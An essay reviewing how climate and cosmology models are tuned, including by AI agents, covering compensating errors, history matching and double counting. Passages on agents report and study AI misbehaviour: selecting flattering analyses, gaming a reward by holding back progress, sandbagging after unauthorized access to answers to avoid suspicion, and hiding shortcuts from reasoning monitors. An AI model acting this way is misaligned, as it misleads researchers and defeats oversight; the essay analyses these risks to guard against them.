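An agent can reach a compensated fit without trying to cheat, by matching targets that cannot distinguish right parameters from wrong ones. This happened in some of the cosmology runs by Tirapongprasert and Ho, and their setup made it hard to avoid. The agent usually left most parameters at their defaults. If an influential parameter stayed at a wrong default and the curve still matched, the parameters the agent changed must have compensated for the error. An optimizer limited to the same few parameters would have done the same.

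An agent can also choose targets or diagnostics that make the result look better than it is. People set the targets in the tuning studies so far, so the agent in this example is hypothetical. When Peatier and colleagues retuned a French atmosphere model to five variables, the version with the best rainfall had large errors in tropical sunlight and heat. If an agent had produced their ten versions and controlled the report, it could have recommended that version and shown only the rainfall maps. Readers would then have got a false idea of the model, even though every number in the report was correct.

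Finally, an agent can score well on the stated measure while defeating its purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. The reward that Li and colleagues used to train their river agent allows this, because the bonuses for evaluations and improvements can outweigh the fit. In the earlier example, an agent that reached a fit of 0.68 in 12 evaluations earned 1.32. An agent that holds back, improving slightly each time and reaching only 0.50 after 12 evaluations, earns 0.50 + 0.24 + 1.10 = 1.84. If both start from the same fit, the smaller rewards along the way give the better run only 0.18 more, which does not close the gap. Li and colleagues do not report that their agent learned to do this, and training improved its fit at all four gauges.

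Each route needs a different remedy. Keeping the scoring program out of the agent's reach prevents tampering, but errors can still compensate for each other without tampering. Fixing the targets in advance stops an agent from picking ones that make the model look good, but there may still be too few targets.

### The argument

The argument that agents raise the risk has five premises:

1. Global targets leave many parameters undetermined.
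2. Agents make search cheap, so teams that use them reach more compensated fits.
3. Agents pursue whatever score people give them.
4. Agents lack the tacit judgement by which experts reject implausible settings.
5. Agents write fluent explanations, which make a bad fit harder to spot.

The conclusion is that a model tuned by an agent is more likely than one tuned by experts to contain an unnoticed compensating error. Easy search and score-chasing affect how often compensating errors arise, while poor judgement and fluent explanations affect how often reviewers miss them. So the conclusion could be true even if agents produced these errors no more often than people do.

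### Undetermined parameters

The evidence for the premise about global targets is strong. In the twin experiment by Stanford and colleagues, only two parameters varied, yet present-day radiation could not distinguish a correct group of solutions from a wrong one. If anything, the premise is too weak, because structural error can mean that only a wrong parameter value fits.

Targets can leave choices open whoever does the tuning. That seems to be a reason to choose better targets rather than to prefer a human, so the comparison between agents and people depends on the other premises. Those premises matter more when the targets leave more open. Whatever settles the open choices, perhaps the default values or the order in which the search tries things, may work less well with an agent than with an expert.

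### Cheap search

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) relates the risk of selective searching to the time and money another trial takes and the number of defensible choices the experimenter has. Studies of human subjects and experiments on AI agents both offer many choices, but recruiting people is expensive, while another trial on an agent takes seconds and costs cents. The paper is about experiments in which agents are the subjects, so it applies to tuning only by analogy. By that analogy, tuning an emulator or a model of a single column of air is riskier than tuning a full climate model, because each run of the full model takes much more computing time.

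The best objection is that simulations usually take most of the computation in tuning, and an agent does not reduce the computation each one needs. The agents in the cosmology and cancer studies ran far fewer simulations than the optimizers they beat. Conventional methods had also made wide searches practical long before agents were used. Peatier and colleagues, for example, emulated 100,000 versions of their model without one.

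Agents do make it cheap to do the skilled work around the simulations, such as writing analysis code and deciding what to compare. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had each agent fit 100 statistical models to a data set and pick one to report. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. At that price, a team could redo its whole evaluation of a tuned model many times and keep the most favourable version.

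Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured what agents do with this freedom. They simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and 18 outcomes, and they asked the agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" from each. With no real effects, a sound test should give a significant result about 5 per cent of the time. GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, reported a significant result in 97 of the 99 trials in which its code ran. Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54 per cent of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88 per cent.

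To test whether GPT-6-Luna had chosen its analyses for their results, the researchers reran it on random subsamples of the same data. It picked its original analysis in 10.1 per cent of the subsamples where that analysis looked at least as significant as before, and in 0.31 per cent of the others. Agents sometimes corrected their results for the number of analyses they had tried, but this did not solve the problem, because they had also chosen which analyses to count.

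How far this applies to model tuning depends on the agent's instructions. Gunsilius and colleagues invited selection by asking for a compelling finding and leaving the method open. An agent that must match fixed targets, scored in a fixed way, has much less to choose from. But if a team asks an agent to tune a model and then show how well it performs, the second task is just as open as the one Gunsilius and colleagues set.

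Tuning is the harder case because new data of the same kind as the tuning data would not expose a compensating error like the one in Model B. New data did expose the false findings in the study by Gunsilius and colleagues. When they ran the agents' chosen analyses on it, the rate of significant results fell back to between 4.1 and 5.9 per cent.

The danger in reaching more compensated fits comes from keeping only the one with the best score. A team that instead compares 50 good fits and sees that they disagree about cloud cover learns that its targets do not determine cloud cover. When a model has a structural error, a more thorough search for the best score can make the model worse. In the earlier example of a model that lacks a layer of haze, a team that tolerates a mismatch of 4 watts per square metre might keep the true cloud reflectivity, while a search that continues until the mismatch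 disappears will always end at the wrong one.

### Agents that stop too early

Some agents search too little for the premise about easy search to apply. On the main river that Li and colleagues studied, the three best language models used an average of 17.7 of their 20 rounds, while the other six models averaged about six rounds.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found something similar in a different setting. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. The tasks did not include tuning a simulation, where an agent can see from a numerical score that it could still improve. The result therefore applies best to parts of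 the job that have no score, such as deciding whether a fit makes physical sense.

Stopping early does not protect against compensating errors. It may keep an agent from adjusting parameters to remove the last of a mismatch caused by structural error, as in the haze example. But an agent that accepts its first good fit cannot tell whether very different parameters would have matched equally well. The cosmology search stopped as soon as the mismatch fell below the noise, and some of those first matches had the wrong parameters.

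### Pursuing the score

Developers train many language models by having an automatic grader score their answers and reinforcing whatever scores well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether such models come to seek the grader's approval. This is hard to observe, because a model that seeks approval behaves the same as one that tries to do the job properly, as long as the grader rewards good work.

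The researchers separated the two by training two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The researchers ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. With a late version, the copy trained to expect a grader that rewards finishing broke the promise 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the copy trained to expect one that rewards honesty. With an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the model had become much more sensitive to the grader.

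Højmark and colleagues note that a model may reason about graders mainly in tasks that resemble its training. Tuning closely resembles that training, since the agent works alone in a computing environment and receives a number at the end. But the o3 versions had no safety training, and breaking a promise is very different from choosing a cloud parameter. The study supports the general claim that training can teach a model to pursue a high score, but it doesn't estimate how often a current agent would do so while tuning.

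An optimizer such as Nelder–Mead can only propose parameter values, but an agent that can run commands may also be able to read files or edit the program that computes the score. If pursuing a score were the only problem, replacing optimizers with agents would reduce the risk, because an optimizer does nothing but search for a better score, while an agent may have other aims that restrain it.

Tirapongprasert and Ho guarded against this by telling their agent not to look for the true parameters, hiding the folder that contained them, and keeping the scoring in a separate program. The instruction alone might not have been enough. Højmark and colleagues recount a case from Anthropic's safety report on its Claude Mythos model, in which the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if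 anyone checks". An agent that did this in a twin experiment would return parameters scattered believably close to the true values, and the experiment would wrongly suggest that the agent avoids compensating errors.

Even an agent that sincerely tries to help and does exactly what people ask will produce a compensated fit if the targets allow it. Evidence of reward-seeking is therefore more relevant to gaming, and perhaps to flattering choices, than to the innocent errors that make up the known cases.

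### Tacit judgement

Experts sometimes reject settings that fit well, because they understand the process behind a parameter or have seen a similar setting go wrong. Few write all of this down, and a language model learns mostly from what people have written.

The tuning studies offer some support for this premise. The cancer agent and even the best river agents sometimes described a process correctly and still made the wrong change.

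Good scores on tuning tests do little to ease this worry. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch*, an earlier report on Epoch's work tasks, that benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade. Tuning studies can easily grade how closely a curve matches its target, but they mostly don't check whether an expert would have rejected the setting, which is much harder to grade.

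Training on examples does not automatically teach an agent the missing judgement either. Li and colleagues trained their river agent to imitate GPT-5 runs, but they kept only runs that ended with a fit above 0.6 and gave more weight to those that scored best. An agent cannot learn from runs selected this way to reject a setting that scores well.

One reply is that experts can write down more of their knowledge. The guide that Tirapongprasert and Ho gave their agent contains advice that modellers usually pass on to one another. According to the guide, if matter clusters too weakly at small scales, the agent should first rule out the simulation's limited resolution as the cause, then weaken the galactic winds. It should adjust the black hole parameters, whose effects are hard to predict, only after that, and it should try two or three values before trusting the direction of the response.

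The same guide shows how written advice can help an agent match the target quickly but lead it to the wrong parameters. It recommends adjusting σ8, the clumpiness of matter, first when clustering is too strong or too weak overall, and changing the total amount of matter only when σ8 cannot explain the mismatch. If the true amount of matter differs from the default, an agent that follows this advice will tend to compensate by changing σ8.

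The stronger reply is that expert judgement has not been reliable protection. The experts who developed E3SM's first version still accepted settings that compensated for one another. Experts later found the problem, which suggests that judgement works better when someone examines the clouds directly than when a team is trying to get a whole model into balance. The premise is probably true of current agents, but less is lost than it implies when experts hand over the tuning.

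### Fluent explanations

Miao and colleagues provide the best evidence that a plausible account can hide selection. They gave agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same data and question but different prior beliefs, for example that immigration does or doesn't weaken support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. In the first of ten rounds, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results. Their results then diverged as they tried different analyses, and diverged further when each agent chose which analysis to report.

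An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 per cent of the reports. Most of the human reviewers, who had doctoral-level training in statistics, passed 78 per cent of a sample of 40. The reviewers saw a summary of each chosen analysis, about as detailed as a normal publication, but not the analyses that the agent had dropped. Someone who reads a short description of a tuned climate model likewise sees the chosen version but not the rejected ones.

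In tuning, the equivalent of a prior belief might be a remark in the instructions that the team expects a climate sensitivity of about 3 °C. It is uncertain whether current agents would skew their tuning towards that value. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with Sonnet 4.6, they got much the same result as Miao and colleagues, but the effect disappeared with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. Yet GPT-6-Luna found an effect in 97 of 99 trials where none existed. Resistance to one kind of pressure evidently doesn't imply resistance to another, and findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

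An agent's written verdict can also change while its numbers barely change. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes a test in which two agents had to select, from several defensible analyses, the result that best fitted a hypothesis. The share of estimates that were significantly negative changed little, from 18.7 to 26.0 per cent for one agent and from 23.4 to 24.7 per cent for the other, with overlapping margins of error. But the first agent reversed its overall verdict on the hypothesis. The river study has a similar mismatch, where the diagnosis described an unsatisfactory fit as well calibrated. For tuning, this suggests that people should read the parameter values and error maps before the agent's summary.

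The main objection to this premise is that agents leave better records than people do. Human modellers rarely write down every setting they tried and dropped, whereas software can log all of an agent's runs. Miao and colleagues argue that agents make selective analysis easier both to carry out and to audit. Sometimes an agent's written reasoning is enough to reveal the selection. In another test by Gunsilius and colleagues, GPT-6-Luna tried six measures of support for welfare and wrote that it chose one because "it has the clearest negative estimate".

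But an agent's reasoning is not a complete record of why it did something. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. This taught the model to leave shortcuts unmentioned more than to avoid them. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while the share that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

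A climate group would not cause this by reading an agent's notebook, because reading it does not train the model. A group that trains its own agent, as Li and colleagues did, could cause it by penalizing reasoning that looks bad. Even at the lower figure, an agent's notes may leave out a shortcut it took. Logs that the agent cannot edit, showing what it ran and which values it used, are better evidence than the reasons it gives.

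### The human record

All the documented compensating errors in full climate models come from tuning by people, which is a fair objection to the claim that AI created the problem. But it is weak evidence that agents are less prone to these errors than people, because no published study has let an agent tune a full climate model. No one knows what share of human-tuned models contain serious compensating errors either, so there is no human rate to compare with that of agents.

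Agents could even reduce the risk, because they can run more diagnostics than people have time for. Ma and colleagues found E3SM's problems by examining one type of cloud at a time, and an agent could do much of that checking for every candidate setting. But extra checks help only if they test separate parts of the model. The cosmology agent examined its mismatches and looked for parameters that could stand in for one another before it started a computationally demanding run. It still produced fits with compensating errors, because it had only one curve to match. The checks also have to be chosen before tuning starts, because otherwise an agent could select the ones that favor its result.

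The argument that agents add to the risk is therefore most convincing when an agent chooses its own targets or diagnostics and people judge the result mainly from its summary. It is least convincing when people set the targets, a separate program computes the score and the agent only proposes parameter values, because the agent is then doing much the same job as an optimizer and its fits should be treated with the same suspicion as an optimizer's.

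A direct test would give experts, an optimizer and an agent the same twin experiment, with the same targets and computing budget, and count how often each accepted a fit in which influential parameters were wrong. Tirapongprasert and Ho plan to compare their agent's search strategy with a human scientist's. That comparison will show which matches the curve in fewer simulations, but it won't show which gets the physics right unless they also compare the errors in the parameters.

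## Tuning processes before global targets

The most direct defence against compensating errors is to tune the parts of a model before the whole. Modellers compare each process, such as the formation of shallow clouds, with its own reference and discard the parameter values that produce a poor match. They then tune the whole model to global targets, using only the remaining values. A team that had checked cloud fraction this way would have rejected the invented Model B, with its sparse and overly reflective clouds, before comparing its reflected sunlight with observations.

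Developers usually test individual formulas by trial and error on one or two cases, and the global tuning that follows can undo the result. Couvreux, Hourdin and colleagues (2021), in *Process-Based Climate Model Development Harnessing Machine Learning*, turned process-level tuning into a systematic procedure. Hourdin, Williamson and colleagues (2020) applied it to LMDZ, the French atmosphere model, in a companion paper with the same title.

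### One column of air and a detailed reference

The procedure starts with a single-column model. This model uses the global model's formulas for turbulence, convection and clouds, while the modeller prescribes how the surroundings affect the column, for example how much heat and moisture the wind brings in.

The reference is a large-eddy simulation, which computes air motions over an area a few kilometres wide on a grid of tens of metres, fine enough to simulate individual cumulus clouds. Both models start from the same conditions and receive the same heat and moisture, so differences between them come from their formulas, not the surrounding weather. Comparisons with satellite data are rarely this clean, because it is hard to reproduce exactly what the instrument sampled and to tell which process caused a mismatch.

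Matching one case is not enough to determine a model's parameters. In the twin experiment by Paul and Proistosescu, very different parameter sets reproduced the clouds over a single site. Couvreux and colleagues recommend tuning against many contrasting cases. A case with a calm, stable layer of air tests almost nothing but the turbulence formula. A cloud-free case and a cumulus case together test whether the model gets its cloud cover from realistic convection. Cases in which a solid deck of low cloud breaks up into separate cumulus clouds extend the test to another type of cloud.

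### History matching

Couvreux and colleagues compare the two models by history matching. Their version has six steps:

1. Choose the cases and targets. Estimate how uncertain each reference value is by rerunning the large-eddy simulation with different grids, domain sizes and formulas.
2. Choose the parameters and a wide plausible range for each.
3. Run the single-column model with a small number of parameter sets, typically about ten for each parameter, spread evenly across the ranges.
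4. Train an emulator for each target on those runs. Each emulator also estimates how uncertain its predictions are.
5. Use the emulators to score up to millions of parameter sets, and discard those that are too implausible.
6. Run the single-column model again with a sample of the sets that remain, train better emulators on the results, and repeat until the remaining space stops shrinking. Each round is called a wave.

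The score in step 5 is the implausibility:

I = |r − m| / √(σ_r² + σ_d² + σ_e²)

Here r is the reference value and m is the emulator's prediction. The three terms under the root are the uncertainty of the reference (σ_r), an allowance for structural error (σ_d) and the uncertainty of the emulator (σ_e).

The usual cutoff is 3. For any distribution with a single peak, at least 95 per cent of the probability lies within three standard deviations of the mean, so a good parameter set is unlikely to fail by chance. A set normally has to pass on every target, but modellers may allow one or two failures when there are many targets, because each added target raises the chance that a good set fails by chance.

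Couvreux and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simple case, a dry layer of air heated from below, with three turbulence parameters. One target is the temperature of the air between 400 and 600 metres, adjusted for pressure. The reference was uncertain by 0.075 °C and the emulator by about 0.042 °C, and the researchers allowed 0.5 °C for structural error. The combined uncertainty is therefore

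√(0.075² + 0.5² + 0.042²) ≈ 0.507 °C

and the method discards any parameter set whose predicted temperature is more than about 1.5 °C from the reference. The table shows the implausibility of three invented predictions, with the allowance of 0.5 °C and with a stricter one of 0.1 °C.

| Predicted error (°C) | Implausibility, 0.5 °C allowance | Implausibility, 0.1 °C allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 (keep) | 2.3 (keep) |
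| 1.2 | 2.4 (keep) | 9.1 (discard) |
| 1.8 | 3.5 (discard) | 13.6 (discard) |

The result depends mainly on the allowance for structural error. With an allowance of 0.5 °C, the temperature target excluded none of the parameter space in the first wave of the actual test. A second target, which measures how far rising air pushes into the layer above, then cut the space to 30 per cent of its original size.

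A parameter set can have a low implausibility because it fits well or because the emulator is uncertain. The method therefore works in waves. Early emulators are rough, so the method keeps doubtful parameter sets until there are enough runs nearby to test them.

Couvreux and colleagues advise against using an optimizer at this stage. An optimizer always returns a best setting, even if the formula is inadequate, whereas history matching can find no acceptable settings, which means that the formula cannot reproduce the reference within the allowed error. Coulon-Decorzens and colleagues got this result when they gave a radiation scheme perfect clouds but no three-dimensional effects. They had to raise the allowed error from 3.5 to 9 watts per square metre to find any acceptable settings.

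### From the column to the globe

LMDZ is a demanding test because experts had already tuned it carefully. The team spent more than two years preparing the full climate model for the latest international comparison, and retuned 15 successive versions by hand during that time.

Hourdin, Williamson and colleagues first varied three of the cloud parameters used in that work. After 20 waves of single-column tests, 0.56 per cent of the parameter space remained, and it included the hand-tuned values. The team then ran the global model with 45 parameter sets from the original ranges and 45 from the remaining space. The clouds' effect on sunlight, averaged by latitude, varied by about 30 watts per square metre in the first group and by less than 10 in the second. The team had not yet used any global targets, but all the other parameters already had their hand-tuned values, which made a reasonable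 result easier to reach.

Next they used a finer vertical grid and varied nine parameters. Thirty waves of single-column tests against 12 targets left 0.02 per cent of the parameter space. The team then added 11 targets for sunlight and heat leaving the planet and ran two more waves of 90 global simulations each, which left 0.004 per cent.

These percentages make the parameters sound better determined than they are. With nine parameters, keeping about a third of each one's range would leave only 0.004 per cent of the parameter space. In practice, the tests narrowed some parameters much more than others. They left a wide range of plausible values for the threshold at which cloud water turns to rain, one of the main controls on the global balance.

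The retuned model matched the observed radiation about as well as the hand-tuned one and simulated the break-up of low cloud better in the single-column tests. The hand-tuned value of one parameter, which controls how rising air behaves near the top of a cloud layer, fell outside the acceptable space. The single-column stage also takes little computation. The team estimates that 20 waves need about as much as one simulated day of a global model.

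The experiments also show that the line between parameter error and structural error depends on which parameters a team varies. When the team varied three parameters on the standard grid, with an allowance of 12 per cent in cloud height, no acceptable settings remained after 12 waves. Some did remain once it varied nine parameters with the same grid and allowance. Part of the apparent structural error had come from the six parameters the team had held fixed.

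### Why keep more than one model

Modelling centres usually contribute only one or two tuned versions of their model to the international comparisons behind Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports. *Toward machine-assisted tuning avoiding the underestimation of uncertainty in climate change projections* (Hourdin, Ferster and colleagues, 2023) examines how much uncertainty this selection leaves out. History matching makes the omission easier to see because it produces a set of acceptable models rather than a single best one.

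If a team publishes only Model B, for example, readers see one projection and can't tell that Model A fits equally well and warms less. *Toward machine-assisted tuning* shows that the choice matters in a real climate model, where automatically selected versions were all consistent with present-day observations but produced different "warming worlds".

The spread of such a collection is an incomplete measure of uncertainty. Every version has the same equations, so they can all share a structural error. The spread also depends on the allowance for error, since a larger allowance admits more versions. History matching lists the versions that have not been ruled out but does not assign them probabilities.

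Bayesian methods do estimate probabilities. *Calibrating subgrid parametrizations of single-column ocean models via simulation-based inference* (2026) applies one to heat mixing in a column of ocean, again with large-eddy simulations as the reference. But Couvreux and colleagues warn that Bayesian calibration needs strong prior information about structural error to give sensible answers.

### Automated tuning of global models

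Other recent studies have automated the tuning of global models, but few constrain individual processes first, and some still return a single best version.

Elsaesser and colleagues (2025) used a neural network emulator to tune NASA's GISS model and produced a set of well-performing versions, which they call a calibrated physics ensemble. According to Schneider (2025), an editor of the journal that published the work, the tuning significantly improved shallow cumulus clouds and Amazon rainfall without making radiation worse. This is encouraging because correcting one part of a model with compensating errors usually does make its radiation worse, but it does not show whether the radiation now depends less on such errors.

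In *Calibrating the GAMIL3-1° climate model using a derivative-free optimization method*, Liang, Tett and colleagues (2025) looked for a single best version of a Chinese atmosphere model. Their optimizer changed each parameter once to measure its effect, then adjusted all of them together. It scored each run on 34 quantities, mostly regional averages of temperature, humidity, pressure, rain and radiation, and tightly constrained the global energy balance.

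| | 10 parameters | 20 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations needed | 29 | 31 |
| Quantities improved, out of 34 | 24 | 25 |
| Final error score (about 7.5 at the start) | 3.5 | 2.87 |

This is very few simulations. But the two experiments moved some of their shared parameters in opposite directions, which Liang and colleagues say may be due to compensating errors. Tuning 20 parameters also left rainfall over land and outgoing heat further from observations than before.

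When the researchers coupled the tuned atmosphere model to an ocean model under pre-industrial conditions, an energy imbalance of 2.0 watts per square metre remained, four times the limit in *ClimateBench v2.0*. They trace about 1.4 watts per square metre of this to an imbalance within the atmosphere model. The coupled model still drifted less and had more realistic sea temperatures than with the default parameters.

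Grundner and colleagues improved one process in the ICON model before tuning the model as a whole. They used a search over possible equations to learn a cloud-cover formula from a high-resolution simulation, then put the formula into the global model. The model's radiation was initially far from observations, so they retuned the model automatically to global averages. This retuning also adjusted some of the new formula's parameters, so it could move them away from the values that the detailed simulation supported.

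The finished model had about 75 per cent less error in cloud cover over the Southern Ocean than the automatically tuned standard version, but the global error in reflected sunlight fell by only 0.11 watts per square metre. Errors elsewhere in the standard version may have partly offset its cloud errors, which would explain this pattern, but Grundner and colleagues did not test for that. They acknowledge that their method is faster because it does not measure how uncertain the parameters are.

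A later ICON study, *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, combines the two approaches. It uses history matching on short global runs to set a plausible range for each parameter, then an optimizer to choose values within those ranges. But the ranges came from the model with its older cloud scheme, so they may not suit the machine-learned scheme as well.

### Reference simulations are models too

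A large-eddy simulation is itself a model that uses simplified formulas for the smallest turbulence, droplets and radiation, so tuning a climate model to it could pass its errors on to the climate model.

The implausibility formula accounts for uncertainty in the large-eddy reference through σ_r, if modellers estimate it well. Couvreux and colleagues varied the settings of one large-eddy model, and the results differed by about as much as those from different groups' models in an earlier comparison. Average temperature and humidity hardly changed, while cloud fraction and cloud water changed more, so those two targets get a larger σ_r. Neither spread would reveal an error that all large-eddy models share.

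The objection is weakest for shallow clouds, because researchers have checked simulations of them against field measurements for decades. It is stronger for ice clouds and deep storms. The LMDZ experiments varied no parameters for high clouds, and Hourdin, Williamson and colleagues suspect that errors in high and low clouds may still offset each other in the hand-tuned model. The compensation that Ma and colleagues found in E3SM also involved high ice clouds, so single-column tuning of the kind demonstrated so far would not have caught it.

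One advantage of detailed simulations over observations is that researchers can run them for a warmer climate, which nobody has yet observed. Couvreux and colleagues call for shared libraries of simulations covering different climates.

### Errors that cancel within one process

Compensation can also occur inside the process that modellers are tuning, as in the retuned LMDZ. Its rising plumes of air moved too fast inside clouds, even more so than in the hand-tuned version, but they covered a smaller area, so they carried about the same amount of air. The team suggests that the formula may describe only the core of each plume, in which case the high speed may not be an error. The speed would matter if another part of the model, such as the rain formula, used it.

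Villefranque, Blanco and colleagues found something similar in the third paper of the series, *Process-based climate model development harnessing machine learning*. They tuned a radiation scheme separately from the climate model, giving it correct clouds so that the tuning could not compensate for the model's cloud errors. The scheme's parameters describe measurable features of clouds, such as their size and how much their layers overlap. Yet the scheme calculated sunlight more accurately with tuned values than with values measured in the detailed simulations, presumably because the tuned values compensated for simplifications in the scheme.

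Tuning each process separately therefore keeps compensating errors within individual processes but does not eliminate them. Errors that cancel within the radiation scheme are easier to find than errors that cancel across clouds, radiation and the ocean, and they are less likely to distort the rest of the model.

### How much error to tolerate

The least certain number in the implausibility formula is the allowance for structural error. Nobody knows its true size, since a team that knew exactly how wrong its equations were could largely correct them. Couvreux and colleagues treat it as a tolerance, the error the modeller would be satisfied with. If no parameter set passes, they say, the team can improve its equations or relax the tolerance.

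Relaxing it can be risky, as an invented example shows. A model's output is 8 + 2p, where p is a parameter between 0 and 1 with a true value of 0.5. At that value the formula gives 9, but the observed value is 12 because a process missing from the model adds 3. With a cutoff of 3, the accepted values are as follows.

| Combined uncertainty | Accepted values of p |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 0.7 | 0.95 to 1 |
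| 1.0 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 1.5 | All |

If a team finds no acceptable parameter values at a tolerance of 0.5 and relaxes the tolerance until some pass, it will keep only values near 1, all of them wrong. The true value passes only when the tolerance is large enough to cover the whole structural error, and at that tolerance the target hardly constrains the parameter.

Yang and colleagues published a method in September 2026 that avoids this by dropping only the targets that the model cannot match even after allowing for uncertainty in the emulator and the data. They expect to lose little information, because neighbouring latitude bands often have smaller structural errors and still constrain the same parameters.

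They tested the method on 100 runs of NCAR's atmosphere model, with 34 parameters and a machine-learned rain formula. Because 100 runs cover a 34-dimensional space very thinly, the method splits the search into many two-parameter problems and then combines the results. If the observations restrict five parameters to 5 per cent of their ranges each, only about 3 in 10 million parameter sets are acceptable, and a search of a million would probably find none even if the equations were sound. They therefore search more densely before concluding that the equations are at fault. The method narrowed the parameter ranges substantially and found versions with smaller errors than the default model on several measures.

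The method's main limitation is that it can detect a structural error only if adjusting the parameters cannot compensate for it. In the earlier haze example, a wrong cloud reflectivity fits exactly, so the method would accept it. Detecting that error would take a separate reference for the clouds.

### Good parts and a wrong total

Even a model with well-tuned parts can miss the global energy balance. In most of the 90 global simulations in the last wave of LMDZ's tuning, the balance had the largest error relative to its tolerance, partly because the team allowed an error of only 0.2 watts per square metre in the balance, compared with 5 for every other radiation target. The team could not simply loosen that tolerance, because the balance sets the model's temperature.

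The target included a deliberate correction. In runs with a fixed sea surface, the team aimed for a surplus of 2.5 watts per square metre, well above the real surplus, because they knew from experience that this gives this particular model the right sea temperatures once they connect it to an ocean. The model seems to lose about 0.5 watts per square metre through an energy leak, and changes in its climate after coupling may explain some of the remaining difference.

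To get a usable model, Hourdin, Williamson and colleagues then picked the five global simulations with the smallest errors, a step they admit goes beyond what history matching permits. The five had parameter values scattered across the remaining space, and the team suggests that these versions may simply have had "the good compensation" to get the balance right. The best one was slightly too warm when run with an ocean, so the team adjusted the rain threshold by hand without checking whether the new setting was still in the acceptable space. The result was about as good as the hand-tuned model overall, with smaller errors in the eastern tropical oceans and a larger warm bias around Antarctica.

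Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. *Semi-automatic tuning of coupled climate models* examines a toy model with fast and slow parts, loosely like an atmosphere and an ocean. When researchers tuned the parts separately, more than one set of parameters was plausible. Some properties of the full model also emerged only when the parts interacted, so no test of a separate part can target them.

Process tuning can limit the size of the final correction. If a team adjusts the balance using only settings that survived the earlier tests, it cannot fix the total by making the shallow clouds badly wrong. If none of those settings gives the right balance, the team knows the fault is elsewhere. The limit works only if the team enforces it at the last step, when the pressure to match the total is greatest. A separate program could reject any other setting, whether a person or an agent proposed it,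 much as one did for healing rates in the cancer study.

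## Testing a tuned model on evidence it was not tuned to

Even after carefully tuning the separate processes, a team usually adjusts the whole model until it matches global targets. The more easily a wrong model could also have matched those targets, the weaker the match is as evidence. Many modellers therefore want to hold back some observations from tuning and use them only to test the finished model. Some philosophers think the usual argument for holding data back is mistaken.

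### Can the same data tune a model and support it?

Using the same data to tune a model and to support it is called double counting. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, quote a common objection from a 2007 chapter by Randall and Wood, that if modellers tuned a model to an observation, agreement with that observation "cannot be used to build confidence in that model". They also quote other scientists who worry about circular reasoning, for example when modellers infer the strength of aerosol cooling from the temperature record and then test the model on the same record.

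Steele and Werndl reply that double counting is legitimate under a standard account of evidence, the Bayesian one. On this account, evidence E supports hypothesis H₁ over H₂ if E was more probable under H₁. The strength of the support is the ratio

Pr(E | H₁) / Pr(E | H₂)

A straight-line model with four possible slopes and four possible intercepts has 16 versions, each with some random error. Tuning the model means finding the versions under which the measured points are most probable. By the definition above, the points support those versions over the others, so the same step both tunes the model and provides support for the versions it selects.

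It is more controversial whether the points can also support the straight line as such over a rival form, such as a curve in t². The philosopher Worrall argued in 2010 that data used to build a specific theory within an accepted framework support the specific theory but not the framework. Steele and Werndl agree where scientists have already fully accepted the framework, since no evidence could then raise their confidence in it. In other cases they compare the two forms by averaging over all the versions of each:

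Pr(E | line) = Σ Pr(E | version) × Pr(version | line)

The last factor is how plausible a version was before anyone saw the data. The data support the line over the curve if the line's versions fit better on average, or if those of its versions that fit were more plausible to begin with.

According to Steele and Werndl, climate scientists already use the same data to tune models and to judge which kind is better. In 2002, Harvey and Kaufmann compared simple climate models driven only by human influences with models that also included natural ones, such as volcanoes. All the models that best fitted the temperature record included natural influences. The same record also narrowed the range for aerosol forcing from between 0 and −3 watts per square metre to between 0 and −1.5.

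### What a tuned match is worth

The Max Planck model is a good test of both views. The team reduced its sensitivity from about 7 °C to 2.8 °C to match past warming. In the earlier approximation, with an aerosol forcing of −1.0 watts per square metre, the low-sensitivity version warms by 0.80 °C and the high-sensitivity version by 1.28 °C. Suppose the observed warming is 0.85 °C and the combined error of the model and the observation is about 0.2 °C (one standard deviation). How strongly the record supports the lower sensitivity then depends on how freely the team could have adjusted the aerosols instead.

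| Aerosol forcing (W/m²) | Support for 2.8 °C over 7 °C |
|---|---|
| Known to be −1.0 | 9.7 to 1 |
| −1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 | 2.3 to 1 |
| −1.0, with a standard deviation of 1.0 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Tuned separately for each version, with only the best fits compared | 1 to 1 |

The strict rule against double counting would give the match no weight in any of these cases. That is too strict for the top row, where the record clearly favours the lower sensitivity even though the team tuned the model to that record. In the middle rows, the high-sensitivity version can also match the record, but only with aerosol values that were less plausible beforehand, so it loses some support. The rule is right for the bottom row, where the match does not help to choose between the two versions.

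So Steele and Werndl are right in principle, but their calculation requires knowing how plausible each setting was before tuning and how well the rejected settings fitted. A reader can't learn either from the finished model. Being told that the tuned model reproduces past warming reveals only the best fit, as in the bottom row. Without the other information, ignoring the match is a reasonable default, and testing the model on held-back evidence is simpler.

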